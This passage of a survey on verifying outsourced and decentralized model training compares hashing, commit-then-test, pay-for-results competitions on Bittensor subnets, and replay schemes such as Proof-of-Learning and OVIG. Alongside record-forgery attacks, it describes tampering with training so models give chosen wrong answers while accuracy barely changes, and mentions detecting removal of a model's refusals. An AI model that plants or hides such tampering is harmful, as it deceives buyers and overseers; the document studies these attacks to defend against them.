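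Other kinds of fingerprint retain some information about distance. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that multiplies each table of weights by a fixed table with fewer columns, then hashes the smaller result, called a *projection*. A cheater cannot change just a few weights without changing the projection. For the optimizer state, Liu and Sharma use an ordinary hash, because they only need to know whether the state at the end of one step is the same as the state at the start of the next. Neither fingerprint shows that anyone trained the model, so the system reruns randomly chosen steps to check that.

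A verifier who has both files can measure the distance between them, usually as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights. The verifier could then reject any model too close to its parent.

Noise can satisfy this rule whatever minimum distance it sets. If a model has *N* weights and the noise has a typical size of σ, the noisy copy is about σ√*N* from the original. For 7 billion weights, √*N* is about 84,000, so a required distance of 10 needs noise of about 0.00012 per weight. If rounding removes some of the noise, the cheater can add slightly more and measure again. Setting a maximum distance doesn't help either, because the cheater can aim for the middle of the permitted range.

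Adding enough noise to meet a large minimum distance might damage the model, but a cheater can meet the minimum without doing damage. In the tiny network above, swapping the two neurons moves the weights a distance of √44, or about 6.6, and leaves every output the same. That is a large change, since setting all the original weights to zero would move them only about 7.5. In a language model, a cheater could cover the whole required distance by changing only the weights for a reserved token that never occurs in ordinary text.

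The rule would also put honest trainers at risk of rejection. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares published models with the models they were trained from. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, left between 0.6% and 18.8% of the weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% unchanged, even though these were complete training runs, one of more than 3,000 steps. These percentages don't measure the distance between models, but they suggest how much honest runs can vary. A minimum suited to supervised fine-tuning could reject good work in reinforcement learning, and a minimum low enough for both would be even easier to meet by adding noise.

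Requiring a minimum change in the weights would also give honest trainers a reason to train badly, because the simplest way to move the weights further is to raise the learning rate. Miahi and Belilovsky used a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and found that training became unstable above about 5 × 10⁻⁶. A trainer who feared missing the minimum would have little room to raise the rate before harming the model.

The pattern of the changes may be more informative than their size. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and methods, and found that the changes fell into visible stripes and overlapped across runs more than chance would predict. Plain noise has no such stripes, though a cheater who knew the pattern could try to imitate it. *OVIG* (2026) makes the related criticism that many systems that rerun part of the training reduce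 a whole stretch of it to one distance between endpoints.

### What hashes do well

Hashes are much more useful for committing a trainer to a result before a test or an audit. Suppose a trainer claims to have completed 1,000 stretches of training, and a verifier will rerun ten of them. If the trainer knew which ten, it could do 1% of the work and invent the rest. If the trainer has to publish a Merkle root of all the checkpoints before the verifier chooses, it must do every stretch correctly or risk being caught.

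The choice of stretches to check must depend on something the trainer cannot predict or influence. Deriving it from the root saves a round of communication, but it lets the trainer search for a favorable selection. If a trainer skipped half of the stretches, the chance that all ten selected stretches were trained honestly is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The trainer can add a random string to the tree, compute a new root, see which ten stretches it would select, and repeat until none of them was skipped. This should take about a thousand attempts, which a laptop can make in well under a second. To prevent this, the verifier can choose the stretches after receiving the root, or the system can derive the choice from a block that doesn't exist yet.

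A hash on a ledger also helps order claims in time. It shows that the file existed by the time of the block, so somebody who publishes a copy later cannot claim to have been first. It doesn't show that the file is new, since a trainer can commit today to a model that someone trained last year. Bob can also abuse the ledger by copying Alice's published hash, waiting for her to reveal the file, and then revealing the same file as his own. Alice can protect herself by adding her name to the data before hashing it. Bob can still copy the hash, but the only file that matches it contains Alice's name.

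For a long run, the order of the records also matters. Liu and Sharma's system links each signed record of a training step to the one before, much as a blockchain links its blocks, so a trainer who later removed or inserted a step would break the chain.

Hashes also work well for detecting substitution, where the verifier looks for a match, as the relay does with the encrypted model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a way for customers to check the fine-tuning of proprietary models. It uses matching hashes to show that nobody has tampered with the recorded data, but not to show that the computation was correct. For that, the customer's software repeats the computation on protected hardware and compares the numbers, allowing for small rounding differences.

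Finally, hashes can identify the versions of a model. A record that contains the hashes of the parent, the training data and the new model shows exactly which files the trainer means. This matters when a verifier compares a model with its supposed parent, because a dishonest uploader might supply a misleading one. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) examines a test for detecting whether someone has removed a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. It concludes that the trusted starting point should be a hash signed by the original publisher or a hardware-attested history, not a parent chosen by the uploader. The signed hash identifies the parent file, but it doesn't prove that another model descends from it, because anyone can list a famous model's hash as the parent of an unrelated file.

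## The case for paying for measured results

Once a trainer has committed to a model, a verifier can test it fairly. Supporters of paying for results argue that this test is all the evidence a buyer needs. Buyers usually want a better model, and proof that the trainer did the computation is of little use to them if the model is no better. They say the verifier should therefore score the returned model on data the trainer could not have seen and pay according to the score, regardless of how the trainer improved the model.

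*Proof of Training (PoT)* (Li, 2023) stresses that rerunning the training can give different results on different GPUs. A verifier who scores the finished model avoids this problem and doesn't need the trainer's hardware, settings or data. For example, a hospital could train a model on records it isn't allowed to share, and the buyer could still measure the result.

Scoring also takes less computation than training, because it doesn't compute gradients and needs far fewer tokens. Testing the old and new versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on 100,000 tokens takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ operations. Fine-tuning the model on 10 million tokens takes 150 times as many.

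Paying for results also lets trainers improve on the buyer's instructions and rewards them when they do. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) object in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* that a verifier who recomputes a prescribed procedure makes no allowance for a trainer who does something better, such as using more data in each step.

### Commit, then test

A fair test requires the trainer to fix the model before seeing the questions. Chenli, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Energy-recycling Blockchain with Proof-of-Deep-Learning*, built a blockchain around this idea. Bitcoin's miners compete to solve a puzzle with no other use, and the proposal has them compete to train a model instead:

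1. A *requester*, who wants the model, publishes the training data.
2. Each miner trains a model and puts its hash in the header of a proposed block. The miner sends the header to the *full nodes*, the computers that check blocks.
3. After a deadline, the requester publishes the test data.
4. The miners test their own models and submit them with the accuracy they claim.
5. The full nodes ignore any model whose header arrived late. They test the others in order of claimed accuracy and accept the first one whose measured accuracy matches the claim.

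As in the relay, the committed hash stops miners from training on the test data or submitting an altered copy of a rival's published model. Sorting the claims saves work because the full nodes need to test only one model if the highest claim is true. In an experiment with a small network that recognizes spoken commands, checking a block took 1.96 seconds on average, while Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes.

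Someone can still copy a rival's hash before the deadline and the matching model afterwards. The two submissions then tie, and the full nodes may accept whichever arrived first. Li's later protocol makes this harder by having each trainer publish a signature on the model, because a copier would need the model, or at least its hash, to produce their own signature. Verifiers also sign their scores before revealing them, which makes it harder for a lazy verifier to copy another's score.

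Both schemes depend on the requester to keep the test data secret until the deadline. Chenli and colleagues assume that the requester colludes with nobody, and leave dishonest requesters to future work. They have miners submit their settings and starting weights so that full nodes can later repeat the training and confirm that nobody used the test data. They did not measure how much computation this check takes.

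### Choosing the starting weights

A model's score depends partly on its random starting weights. A trainer could try many sets and keep the luckiest, or begin work before the competition opens. Su, Larangeira and Tanaka (2023), in *Provably Secure Blockchain Protocols from Distributed Proof-of-Deep-Learning*, limit both tricks with a structure they call "hash-training-hash":

- **Hash.** The trainer hashes the latest block together with a number of its choice, and keeps changing the number until the hash falls below a threshold. The successful hash determines the network's design, its starting weights and the random seed for training.
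- **Training.** The trainer trains this network and saves checkpoints.
- **Hash.** The trainer hashes the finished model with its accuracy and number of steps. If the result falls below another threshold, the model is eligible for a block. Otherwise the trainer must train further or start again.

Nobody knows the latest block in advance, so nobody can prepare the starting weights early. Trying another set means solving the opening puzzle again. If one hash in a trillion succeeds and a GPU makes 20 billion attempts per second, each set takes about 50 seconds to obtain, and 100 sets take about 83 minutes. Cherry-picking therefore takes more computation but remains possible. A harder puzzle would deter it better but would take computing power away from training, so Su and colleagues keep the puzzle easier than Bitcoin's.

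The closing hash works like a lottery, and a cheater could get another ticket by flipping one bit in the weights. Su and colleagues prevent this by having verifiers check that the model follows from its checkpoints. They also choose blocks by accuracy on the training data, so commitments don't all have to arrive before the test data appear. The requester later uses test data to choose among the models from several blocks.

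Trainers may continue from one another's published models if they include the earlier model in the opening hash. The scheme splits the reward in proportion to training steps, so it pays for verified effort as well as results. For example, a trainer who adds 300 steps to someone else's 700 receives 30%.

### Gauntlet and Covenant-72B

The largest experiments with paying for results run on Bittensor, a blockchain that rewards AI work in separate competitions called subnets. Bittensor calls its trainers miners and its verifiers validators. Lidin and colleagues designed a scoring system called Gauntlet for Templar, a Bittensor project that let anyone help train a model with 1.2 billion weights.

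Gauntlet's trainers submit updates to a shared model. The verifier measures the model's loss before and after applying a scaled-down version of one trainer's update:

score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

Here θ is the current weights, Δ is the update, β is a small step size, and L(θ, D) is the loss on a random sample D of the training data. If the update lowers the loss from 3.000 to 2.998, it scores 0.002.

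A free-rider could score well by copying another trainer's update, or by registering twice and submitting the same one both times. To discourage this, Gauntlet assigns each trainer different data in every round. The verifier scores the update on the assigned data as well as on random data. Training on particular examples usually lowers the loss on those examples most, so an honest trainer's update should do better on the assigned data. The verifier records +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, and keeps a running average μ:

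new μ = γ × old μ + (1 − γ) × (+1 or −1)

The constant γ sets how slowly the average, μ, changes. A trainer who passes 80% of the comparisons averages 0.6. A copier's update comes from somebody else's data, so it is about as likely to pass a comparison as to fail it, and μ typically stays within 0.23 of zero when γ = 0.9.

Scores vary greatly from round to round, but within a round the better trainers tend to rank higher. Gauntlet therefore ranks a few trainers against each other each round (five in the Templar run) and updates their ratings with OpenSkill, a system for rating players of multiplayer games. In a simulation, a trainer who processed 800,000 tokens per round quickly overtook one who processed 400,000, and a trainer whose model was three rounds out of date fell behind.

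A trainer's final score is the rating multiplied by μ. To set payments, Gauntlet subtracts the lowest final score from all the others and squares the results. A trainer whose score is twice as far above the lowest earns four times as much, so people with several GPUs earn more by combining them than by registering each one separately.

After 20,000 rounds, the model scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, the same as a conventionally trained model after the same number of steps. On two other tests, it scored 71.4% and 59.2%, while the conventional model scored 71.9% and 58.9%. Lidin and colleagues estimate that the network used 100 to 200 billion tokens, so it may have used more data than the conventional model, which used 120 billion. They also acknowledge that Gauntlet could miss some malicious trainers, and that a single bad update could get through before the trainer's score falls.

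The Covenant run used Gauntlet to train a much larger model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Lidin and colleagues compare it with K2, a 65-billion-weight model trained conventionally on 1.4 trillion tokens. K2 scored 65.5% on MMLU, slightly below Covenant's model, and 82.9% on HellaSwag, slightly above it.

Covenant shows that a scoring system can select updates good enough to train a large model, but it doesn't report how many free-riders received payment. The hardware requirement also kept the group small, so Gauntlet may not have faced many determined cheaters. Comparing assigned with random data requires the verifier to have both, so trainers can't keep their data private under Gauntlet, although that privacy is one of the main attractions of paying for results.

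### Copied models in open competitions

Other subnets have trainers compete with complete models. *LLM pretraining* (Macrocosmos, Taoverse and colleagues, 2024) describes an early competition on Subnet 9. Trainers had to publish their models, and anyone could download the leading model and train it further. The rules therefore had to allow trainers to build on each other's work without paying for copies of it.

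Each trainer recorded their model's hash and location on the blockchain, which established whose model came first. Verifiers compared the models by *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, calculated by raising *e* to the power of the loss. To win, a later model needed a perplexity more than 0.5% lower than the earlier one's. If the earlier model scored 10.00 on a batch of text, the later one had to score below 9.95. The best model's trainer received more than 95% of the reward.

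Subnet 97 runs a competition to compress a model with 35 billion weights into one with at most 5.25 billion. The rules in unarbos' *Distil* combine three defenses against copying. They permanently bar any model with the same SHA-256 hash as an earlier submission. Changing one bit of a model changes its hash, so the verifier also compares outputs, and flags two models as copies if their errors on two prompts follow almost exactly the same pattern. Finally, a challenger's error must be more than 1% lower than the leader's.

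A third competition replaced the Covenant project on Subnet 3. According to TAO Daily's *Teutonic SN3 is cooking a 24B looped transformer*, Covenant's developer left the subnet, and a new team rebuilt it under the name Teutonic. Its trainers start from the current best model, the "king", and try to improve it in any way they like. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the model card for the result, describes how a challenger takes the title:

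1. The hash of the block containing the submission determines which text sequences to use.
2. The verifier measures both models' loss on every sequence and subtracts the challenger's from the king's.
3. The verifier draws 10,000 random samples from these differences, with repeats allowed, and averages each one. The spread of the averages shows how much the result depends on the choice of sequences.
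4. The challenger wins if a cautious estimate from the low end of this spread exceeds 0.0015.

The competition ran for 70 days in the summer of 2026 and produced 203 new kings from 2,163 duels. The test allows about a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false win. If every challenger had been a worthless copy, only about two should have won by luck, so nearly all the wins probably reflect real improvements on the test data. The best king has 8.6 billion weights, about an eighth as many as Covenant's model, and scores 75.3% on MMLU against Covenant's 67.1%. This is strong evidence that paying for results can produce better models without any record of how trainers made them.

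### How much of a score is luck

Teutonic can detect small gains because it uses a large test. TAO Daily reports that the test has 10,000 samples, whereas Duan and colleagues assume 100 test cases in their simulation.

Suppose the old model in the relay answers 70% of such questions correctly. An honest trainer raises this to 72%, and a free-rider returns a copy with noise too faint to change any answers. On average, the honest trainer's model corrects six of the old model's mistakes per 100 questions and makes four new ones. Its average lead is two questions, and the standard deviation of the lead is

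√(100 × (0.10 − 0.02²)) ≈ 3.2 questions,

where 0.10 is the share of questions on which exactly one of the two models is right. The honest trainer scores higher about 68% of the time, ties about 10% of the time and loses about 22% of the time. Winning 95% of the time would take about 670 questions. If the two models faced different questions, it would take about 2,800.

A free-rider can improve these odds by entering several copies. Suppose it submits 20, each with enough noise added to correct four answers per 100 and spoil four others, on average. If these changes are independent, each copy's score has a standard deviation of about 2.8 questions, and the best of the 20 will score about 75 on average, compared with the honest trainer's 72. Requiring a deposit for every entry makes this more expensive, but the test itself can't prevent it.

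Measuring loss helps because loss depends on the probability a model gives to every token in a text, so a small improvement can lower it without changing any answer from wrong to right. Suppose the differences in loss between the two models in a Teutonic duel have a standard deviation of 0.05 per sequence. Over 10,000 sequences, the average difference has a standard error of 0.0005. The cautious estimate is about three standard errors below the measured improvement, so a challenger's measured loss must be about 0.003 lower than the king's to win.

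Luck during training also affects a model's score. Ralph, the competition on Subnet 40, measured this noise at 0.013 bits per byte of text (two standard deviations). A larger test can't remove it, because the models themselves differ. The noise doesn't matter to a buyer who only wants a good model, but it does to anyone who treats the score as evidence of skill or effort.

Requiring a minimum margin of improvement protects against luck and trivial edits, but it leaves honest trainers with small gains unpaid. It can also delay progress. Macrocosmos and colleagues found that the leader on Subnet 9 could profit by keeping a better model unpublished until someone else took the lead. They tried a margin of 0.1% and planned one that shrinks over time.

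### What a good score can miss

Trainers optimize for whatever the test measures. Subnet 9 drew its test from a huge public collection of web text, which is hard to memorize, but testing on it gave trainers little reason to use other kinds of data. The developers had already replaced an earlier collection after finding that its poor quality was limiting the models' performance.

A smaller pool is easier to exploit. Distil's repository lists 500 cached prompts, and each test uses 40 of them. If the pool is public and rarely changes, a trainer could train on all of it. According to Distil's rules, the selection also depends on the block number, which anyone can predict. Teutonic instead uses the block's hash, which nobody knows until the block exists. Even so, Teutonic's model card doesn't document whether the training data included questions from public benchmarks such as MMLU, so its scores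 on those may overstate the model's ability.

Some useful training doesn't improve the score immediately. Training on medical texts in Swahili might add valuable knowledge to a model without improving its score on English web pages. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the trainers' data and the test data will affect the results. Frequent scoring can also reward short-term gains. Lowering the learning rate, for example, often reduces the loss quickly but can slow later progress if done too soon. During the first half of the Templar run, the loss fell faster than in conventional training, and Lidin and colleagues suggest that participants may have tuned their settings for immediate improvement. By the end, the two models had similar benchmark scores.

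A trainer can also sabotage a model without lowering its score much. Macrocosmos and colleagues describe two ways to stop rivals from building on a published model. A trainer can shrink certain weights so far that further training barely changes them, or enlarge rarely used ones so that further training damages the model. This would be especially harmful in a relay, where each buyer wants a model that the next trainer can improve.

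Verifiers need incentives too. *BT Weight Copier* (2024) reports that some Bittensor validators did not evaluate the trainers' work themselves, because evaluation is costly. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) analyzed nearly two years of data from every active subnet and found that earnings depended strongly on stake (the money participants had committed to the network) and only weakly on performance. A network designed to pay for results may therefore pay largely for stake.

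Finally, a good score doesn't show who did the work. A buyer might be satisfied with a better model that the trainer copied from a public website, though the buyer could have downloaded it for free. In the relay, the same trick would give someone a share of a model they had contributed nothing to.

Some Bittensor projects have begun to check or pay for the work as well. Under *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025), Subnet 9 replaced its winner-takes-all contest with joint training and payments proportional to each trainer's work. Subnet 47 has trainers commit to their models before it selects an audit sample, then replays part of the recorded work. Ralph holds that "a score is only worth the execution behind it", so it requires every scored run to use its official software on hardware that can attest to what it ran.

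## The case for rerunning sampled steps within a tolerance

Supporters of *replay* believe that only the training process can show that a trainer did the work, so a verifier should rerun part of it. The verifier starts from a checkpoint that the trainer committed to, repeats the next stretch of training, and compares the result with the trainer's next checkpoint. The verifier accepts a small mismatch, called the *tolerance*, to account for differences in hardware.

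A buyer who checks only a model's accuracy can end up paying for one whose training was tampered with. In an experiment in *OVIG*, interfering with parts of two 10,000-step training runs made each model give chosen wrong answers on all ten targeted inputs. Yet the accuracy of ResNet-152, an image classifier, fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%, and the language model Qwen3-4B became 0.024 percentage points more accurate at predicting individual tokens.

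### Why honest reruns differ

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of a sum can change the answer. In bfloat16, for example, the next number above 256 is 258. Adding 256, 0.5 and −256 can then give two different results:

- (256 + 0.5) − 256 = 0, because 256.5 rounds to 256.
- (256 − 256) + 0.5 = 0.5.

Computers use floating-point addition, which rounds its results. Unlike ordinary addition, it isn't *associative*, so grouping the terms differently can change the sum. GPUs often add in 32-bit precision, which makes the rounding errors much smaller but doesn't remove them.

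A GPU divides a long sum among many small processors and then combines their partial results. The order of the additions depends on the chip and the software, so two GPUs can compute slightly different gradients from the same batch. The two runs then start the next step from slightly different weights, which makes their gradients diverge further.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) measured this growth in *Proof-of-Learning* using ResNet-20, a small image classifier trained for 78,000 steps. They expressed the gap between a run and its replay as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. When they replayed one step at a time, starting each step from the original run's weights, the gap was about 0.001. When they repeated the whole run from the same starting weights with the same batches, the gap was 0.955, so the second run ended almost as far from the first as an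 independently trained model would.

Settings that force the software to use repeatable operations reduced the gap to 0.569, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. Some researchers have since tried to remove the noise altogether. Jia and colleagues instead have the verifier replay short stretches of training, each starting from one of the trainer's checkpoints, so errors have little time to accumulate.

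### Proof-of-Learning

In the Proof-of-Learning scheme, the trainer keeps a record of the run. The record contains a checkpoint for every *k* steps, the list of examples in each batch, a hash of those examples, and the learning rate and other settings. The trainer encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and timestamps it so that nobody else can claim it.

The verifier checks the record in four stages:

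1. **Start.** The starting weights must either have a verified record of their own or look random. For random weights, the verifier uses a statistical test to compare them with the distribution that the trainer declared. ResNet-20 failed this test after about seven training steps, so a trainer can't easily pass off a trained model as a random start.
2. **Ranking.** The verifier measures how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next. It ranks these moves within every *epoch*, one full pass through the training data.
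3. **Replay.** It reruns the *Q* largest moves in each epoch.
4. **Comparison.** It accepts the record if every replayed checkpoint lies within a distance δ of the trainer's.

The tolerance δ must be larger than the error of an honest replay and smaller than the distance between unrelated models. For single steps of ResNet-20, δ can be anywhere from 0.001 to 1. Replaying longer stretches of training narrows this range because the error of an honest replay grows with the number of steps.

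Ranking steps by how much they change the weights helps expose a spliced training record. Suppose a thief fine-tunes a stolen model for one epoch, then puts a short genuine run from random weights in front of the fine-tuning record. Every step is genuine except the jump where the two parts meet. A verifier who replays 200 of the 78,000 steps at random has a 1-in-390 chance of finding the jump. The jump is far larger than any genuine step, so a verifier who starts with the largest changes finds it immediately.

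Jia and colleagues point out that trainers commonly save a checkpoint every epoch anyway, so the record needn't take up extra storage. But then each epoch has only one move, and a verifier who replays one move per epoch has to rerun the entire training. With ten checkpoints per epoch, the verifier can replay only the largest move in each epoch and do a tenth of the work, but the trainer has to store ten times as much. For a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, each checkpoint takes up 14 gigabytes, plus the optimizer state.

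The paper considers having the trainer save hashes of the weights to reduce this burden. Ordinary hashes don't work here because the replayed weights rarely match the trainer's exactly, so the paper suggests *locality-sensitive hashing*, which gives similar fingerprints to similar inputs, as future work.

They also claimed that faking a record would take at least as much computation as training. One way to fake it is to work backwards from the finished model. To undo a single step, the forger needs to find earlier weights W₀ that satisfy

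W₀ − η∇L(W₀) = W₁,

where W₁ is the known later weights, η is the learning rate and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. The unknown W₀ also determines the gradient, so the forger has to guess, compute a gradient, and correct the guess. Even one guess takes about as much computation as a training step. In the experiments, the starting weights that this method produced also failed the randomness test. Jia and colleagues could not prove that working backwards always takes as much computation as training, so they stated it as a conjecture.

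### How false records could pass

A forger only needs a record that the verifier will accept, not a reconstruction of a real training run, and the tolerance leaves some room for error. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, were the first to exploit this and produce acceptable records with less computation than training requires.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, agreed with that conclusion but found the forgery method unreliable. It depended on widely spaced checkpoints and a loose tolerance, and the verifier controls both. In one of the original test settings, it stopped working when they made the spacing and the tolerance ten times smaller. They also identified two broader weaknesses, which a forger can exploit with much less computation.

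A forger can exploit a fixed tolerance by making very small moves. Suppose an honest training step moves the model's weights by a distance of 1 and the tolerance is 0.1. A forger could submit checkpoints that are only 0.01 apart and declare training settings under which the replay also moves the weights by no more than 0.01. The replayed and claimed checkpoints would then differ by at most 0.02, so the verifier would accept the record, whatever data it lists.

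Tightening the tolerance may lead to honest work being rejected, because the noise in honest replays varies during training and a limit that suits a step with little noise may be too strict for a noisier one. Fang and colleagues prove that, for any chosen share of honest replays, each step has a smallest tolerance that accepts that share. Nobody knows how to calculate this tolerance, because the noise depends on the trainer's hardware and software.

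They propose a partial remedy that scales the tolerance with the size of the move. The verifier rejects a move if the claimed and replayed versions differ by more than the length of the shorter one. In the example, this lowers the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 or less. Two unrelated moves of length 0.01 would typically differ by about 0.014, so the verifier would usually reject them. Any accepted move must also point within 60 degrees of its replay. The rule stopped all the attacks known at the time, but they could not prove that it would stop every attack.

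The other weakness is that a forger can predict which moves the verifier will replay. If the verifier checks the five largest moves in each epoch, the forger can make five large moves honestly and invent the rest. Jia and colleagues had foreseen something like this and suggested checking more moves, adding some random ones, or testing the model's performance along the way. Choosing moves at random keeps the forger from predicting which ones will be checked, but it can easily miss a single jump like the one in the spliced record.

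Even a verifier who replayed every step with an ideal tolerance could not prove that forging a record takes as much computation as training. Proving this would require showing that knowing the final weights gives no shortcut to a valid record that ends with them. Whether such a shortcut exists depends on the shape of the loss. If the loss is *convex*, like a bowl, it typically has a single lowest point, and every run that trains for long enough ends there. The loss of a neural network has many low points, which different runs reach by different routes. Researchers can't yet determine whether somebody who knows one of these points can find a valid route to it that takes less computation than training. Fang and colleagues conclude that a provably secure version of Proof-of-Learning requires a better understanding of how deep networks learn.

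Their own attempts suggest that such a shortcut is hard to find. They tried to steer a new model toward a known one by reordering the training data, but none of the individual examples they tested moved it any closer. Creating artificial data didn't work either. Independently trained copies of ResNet-20 ended up about 71 apart on average, which is farther than each copy's weights are from zero (about 55).

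Many of these attacks suit disputes over model ownership, where the trainer supplies the whole record, including the settings and the data. A buyer who commissions training can set both in advance, so a free-rider could not declare a tiny learning rate or doctored examples to explain a noisy copy.

### Drawing the intervals after the commitment

The *OVIG* protocol, published in 2026 for outsourced fine-tuning, fixes the task in this way. It also keeps the choice of what to replay secret until the trainer has committed to the whole run:

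1. **Task.** The owner publishes Merkle roots of the starting model and the data. The owner also publishes the batch order, random seeds, optimizer settings, number of steps and tolerance.
2. **Training.** The trainer saves a checkpoint every *s* steps, with the optimizer state if there is one. The number *s* is the *stride*, and the steps between two checkpoints form an interval.
3. **Commitment.** The trainer publishes a Merkle root of the finished model and another of the full sequence of checkpoints. The sequence must begin with the owner's model and end with the returned one. Each checkpoint in between ends one interval and starts the next, so a trainer cannot hide a jump between intervals.
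4. **Draw.** The protocol combines these roots with a random value that didn't exist before, such as the hash of a later block. The result determines which intervals to check.
5. **Replay.** The trainer reveals the checkpoints at both ends of the chosen intervals. Each member of a committee reruns the intervals and compares the results.
6. **Verdict.** The trainer receives payment if a majority of the committee accepts every interval. Otherwise it loses the reward and some or all of its deposit.

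The relay proposal could not adopt the first step unchanged, because its trainers use their own data. They would have to commit to that data before training and show it to the committee during a check. *OVIG* does not keep the data private at that stage.

### Comparing gradients

After a replay, a committee member has two versions of the final checkpoint, its own and the trainer's. Proof-of-Learning would measure the distance between their weights, whereas *OVIG* computes the gradient of each version on the same batch and compares the gradients.

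The difference in gradients also depends on how sharply the loss curves along each weight. Suppose a model has two weights, *x* and *y*, and its loss is 50*x*² + 0.5*y*². The gradient is 100*x* for the first weight and *y* for the second. If a cheater changes *x* by 0.01, the gradient changes by 1, but the same change to *y* changes the gradient by only 0.01. Both changes move the weights the same distance, so a verifier who measured only distance could not tell which one had the larger effect on the gradient.

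The committee also sorts the gradient differences and compares 23 percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th, with a published limit for each. It does the same for the relative differences, so an interval has to pass 46 comparisons. The percentiles can distinguish sets of differences that a single number cannot. For example, ten differences of 1 give the same usual distance (the square root of the sum of squares) as nine zeros and one difference of 3.16, about 3.16 in each case. But the median and the largest difference are both 1 in the first set, while in the second they are 0 and 3.16.

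The limits come from honest training. Before the job begins, the owner or a delegate runs a short part of the task on several kinds of GPU and records the largest difference for each gradient value. Percentiles of these differences form the raw limits, which the protocol multiplies by a safety factor. The attack tests used a factor of three.

For one part of Qwen3-4B with about 25 million weights, calculating the percentiles from every gradient value took 7.3 seconds per check. A random sample of 200,000 values gave nearly the same profile in 0.035 seconds.

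### How well the limits separate honest runs from cheating

The researchers calibrated the limits on ten types of GPU, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. They used two language models, an image classifier and an image generator. When they set the limits from the first 100 steps, with no safety factor, the check wrongly rejected at most 0.433% of the next 3,000 honest steps.

With the safety factor applied, limits set on a mathematics dataset rejected 1.1% of honest intervals when reused on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, and limits set on Alpaca rejected none on the mathematics data. Changing the verifier's GPU among three Nvidia types caused no false rejections.

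Even a small rate of wrongful rejection matters, because one rejected interval fails the trainer. If the check wrongly rejects 1.1% of intervals and the committee opens 25, an honest trainer fails about one audit in four. At 0.433%, it fails about one in ten. Owners would therefore need to calibrate on a task close to the real one and keep the safety factor.

The researchers then tested four kinds of cheating:

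- leaving out a tenth of each batch
- reusing an old gradient
- secretly training in lower precision
- altering the input data

The check detected every case on all four models, with no false rejections. At a stride of 1, typical differences were roughly 700 to 2.4 million times the published limit. These results cover only intervals that the committee opened. A cheater can still escape detection if the faked intervals aren't drawn, so the deposit has to deter cheaters from taking that chance.

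A more careful cheater would stay just within the limits. To imitate one, the researchers added to each gradient a push toward a wrong answer, as large as the check allowed. They tested this attack on 100 inputs for which the model only narrowly preferred the right answer. With no check, the attack changed 86 of the 100 answers from Qwen3-4B and all 100 from both the image classifier ResNet-152 and the language model BERT-large. With the gradient check, it changed none.

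Checking the distance between weights, in the style of Proof-of-Learning, worked less well, especially over long intervals. The percentages below are the shares of answers the attack changed.

| Check | Model | Stride 1 | Stride 10 | Stride 100 | Stride 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight distance | BERT-large | 2% | 4% | 5% | 11% |
| Weight distance | Qwen3-4B | 0% | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| Weight distance | ResNet-152 | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
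| Gradient profile | All three | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Two other methods also failed on Qwen3-4B. One, which checks for signs that a model has memorized the data it supposedly just trained on, allowed 86% of the changes. The other, which compares the model's behavior with that of six honest reruns, allowed 64%. The attack therefore got past every rival method in at least one setting.

This is good evidence for comparing gradients, but the researchers tested only what each method measures, not its complete protocol. They also designed the new check and built the versions of the older ones themselves. The careful attack lasted only 100 steps, while a real job might run for a million, and the paper doesn't measure the cumulative effect of changes that each stay within the tolerance.

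### What the checks require

The researchers estimated the extra computation needed to check a million-step run that trains about 25 million of Qwen3-4B's weights. A stride of 2,000 steps divides the run into 500 intervals. Having a committee of five check 5% of them would increase total computation by 14.3%, not counting the initial calibration. Checking 1% would add 3.1%, and checking 10% would add 28.4%.

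A longer stride also reduces the evidence the trainer has to keep. Saving every step would take 90.6 tebibytes, while saving every 2,000th step takes 46.5 gibibytes. The data sent to each committee member shrinks by the same factor of about 1,996. Most of this reduction comes from keeping 2,000 times fewer checkpoints. The gradient check makes the longer stride possible, since a weight-distance check is much easier to fool over such long intervals.

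Training a whole model would need far more storage. With AdamW, a checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model contains the weights and two running averages for each. In 32-bit format, that is 84 gigabytes. The trainer would have to keep about 42 terabytes for 500 intervals, and each committee member would need to download about 4 terabytes to check 25 of them, which would be slow over a home internet connection.

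The security of *OVIG* depends on an honest majority in the committee and an honest calibration. The calibrated limits may also stop working after a major change to the model, hardware or software. *OVIG* does not cover attacks on the optimizer state, although AdamW's averages influence later updates. The protocol can reject only deviations that show up in the gradients, so it does not prove that the trainer followed every instruction.

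### Fingerprints that tolerate noise

Proof-of-Learning left locality-sensitive hashing for later work. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) now uses it for a related task, checking that somebody ran a particular model on a particular text. It fingerprints the model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an output.

The method relies on rounding affecting large activations less than small ones. Small activations often result from large numbers that nearly cancel, as in the sum of 256, 0.5 and −256, where one order of addition gives exactly zero and another does not. In a test on 2,000 queries to Llama-3.1-8B, 99.2% of the 64 largest activations per query had exactly the same exponent (the power of two) during text generation and in a later check. Among all 4,096 activations, only 91.5% did.

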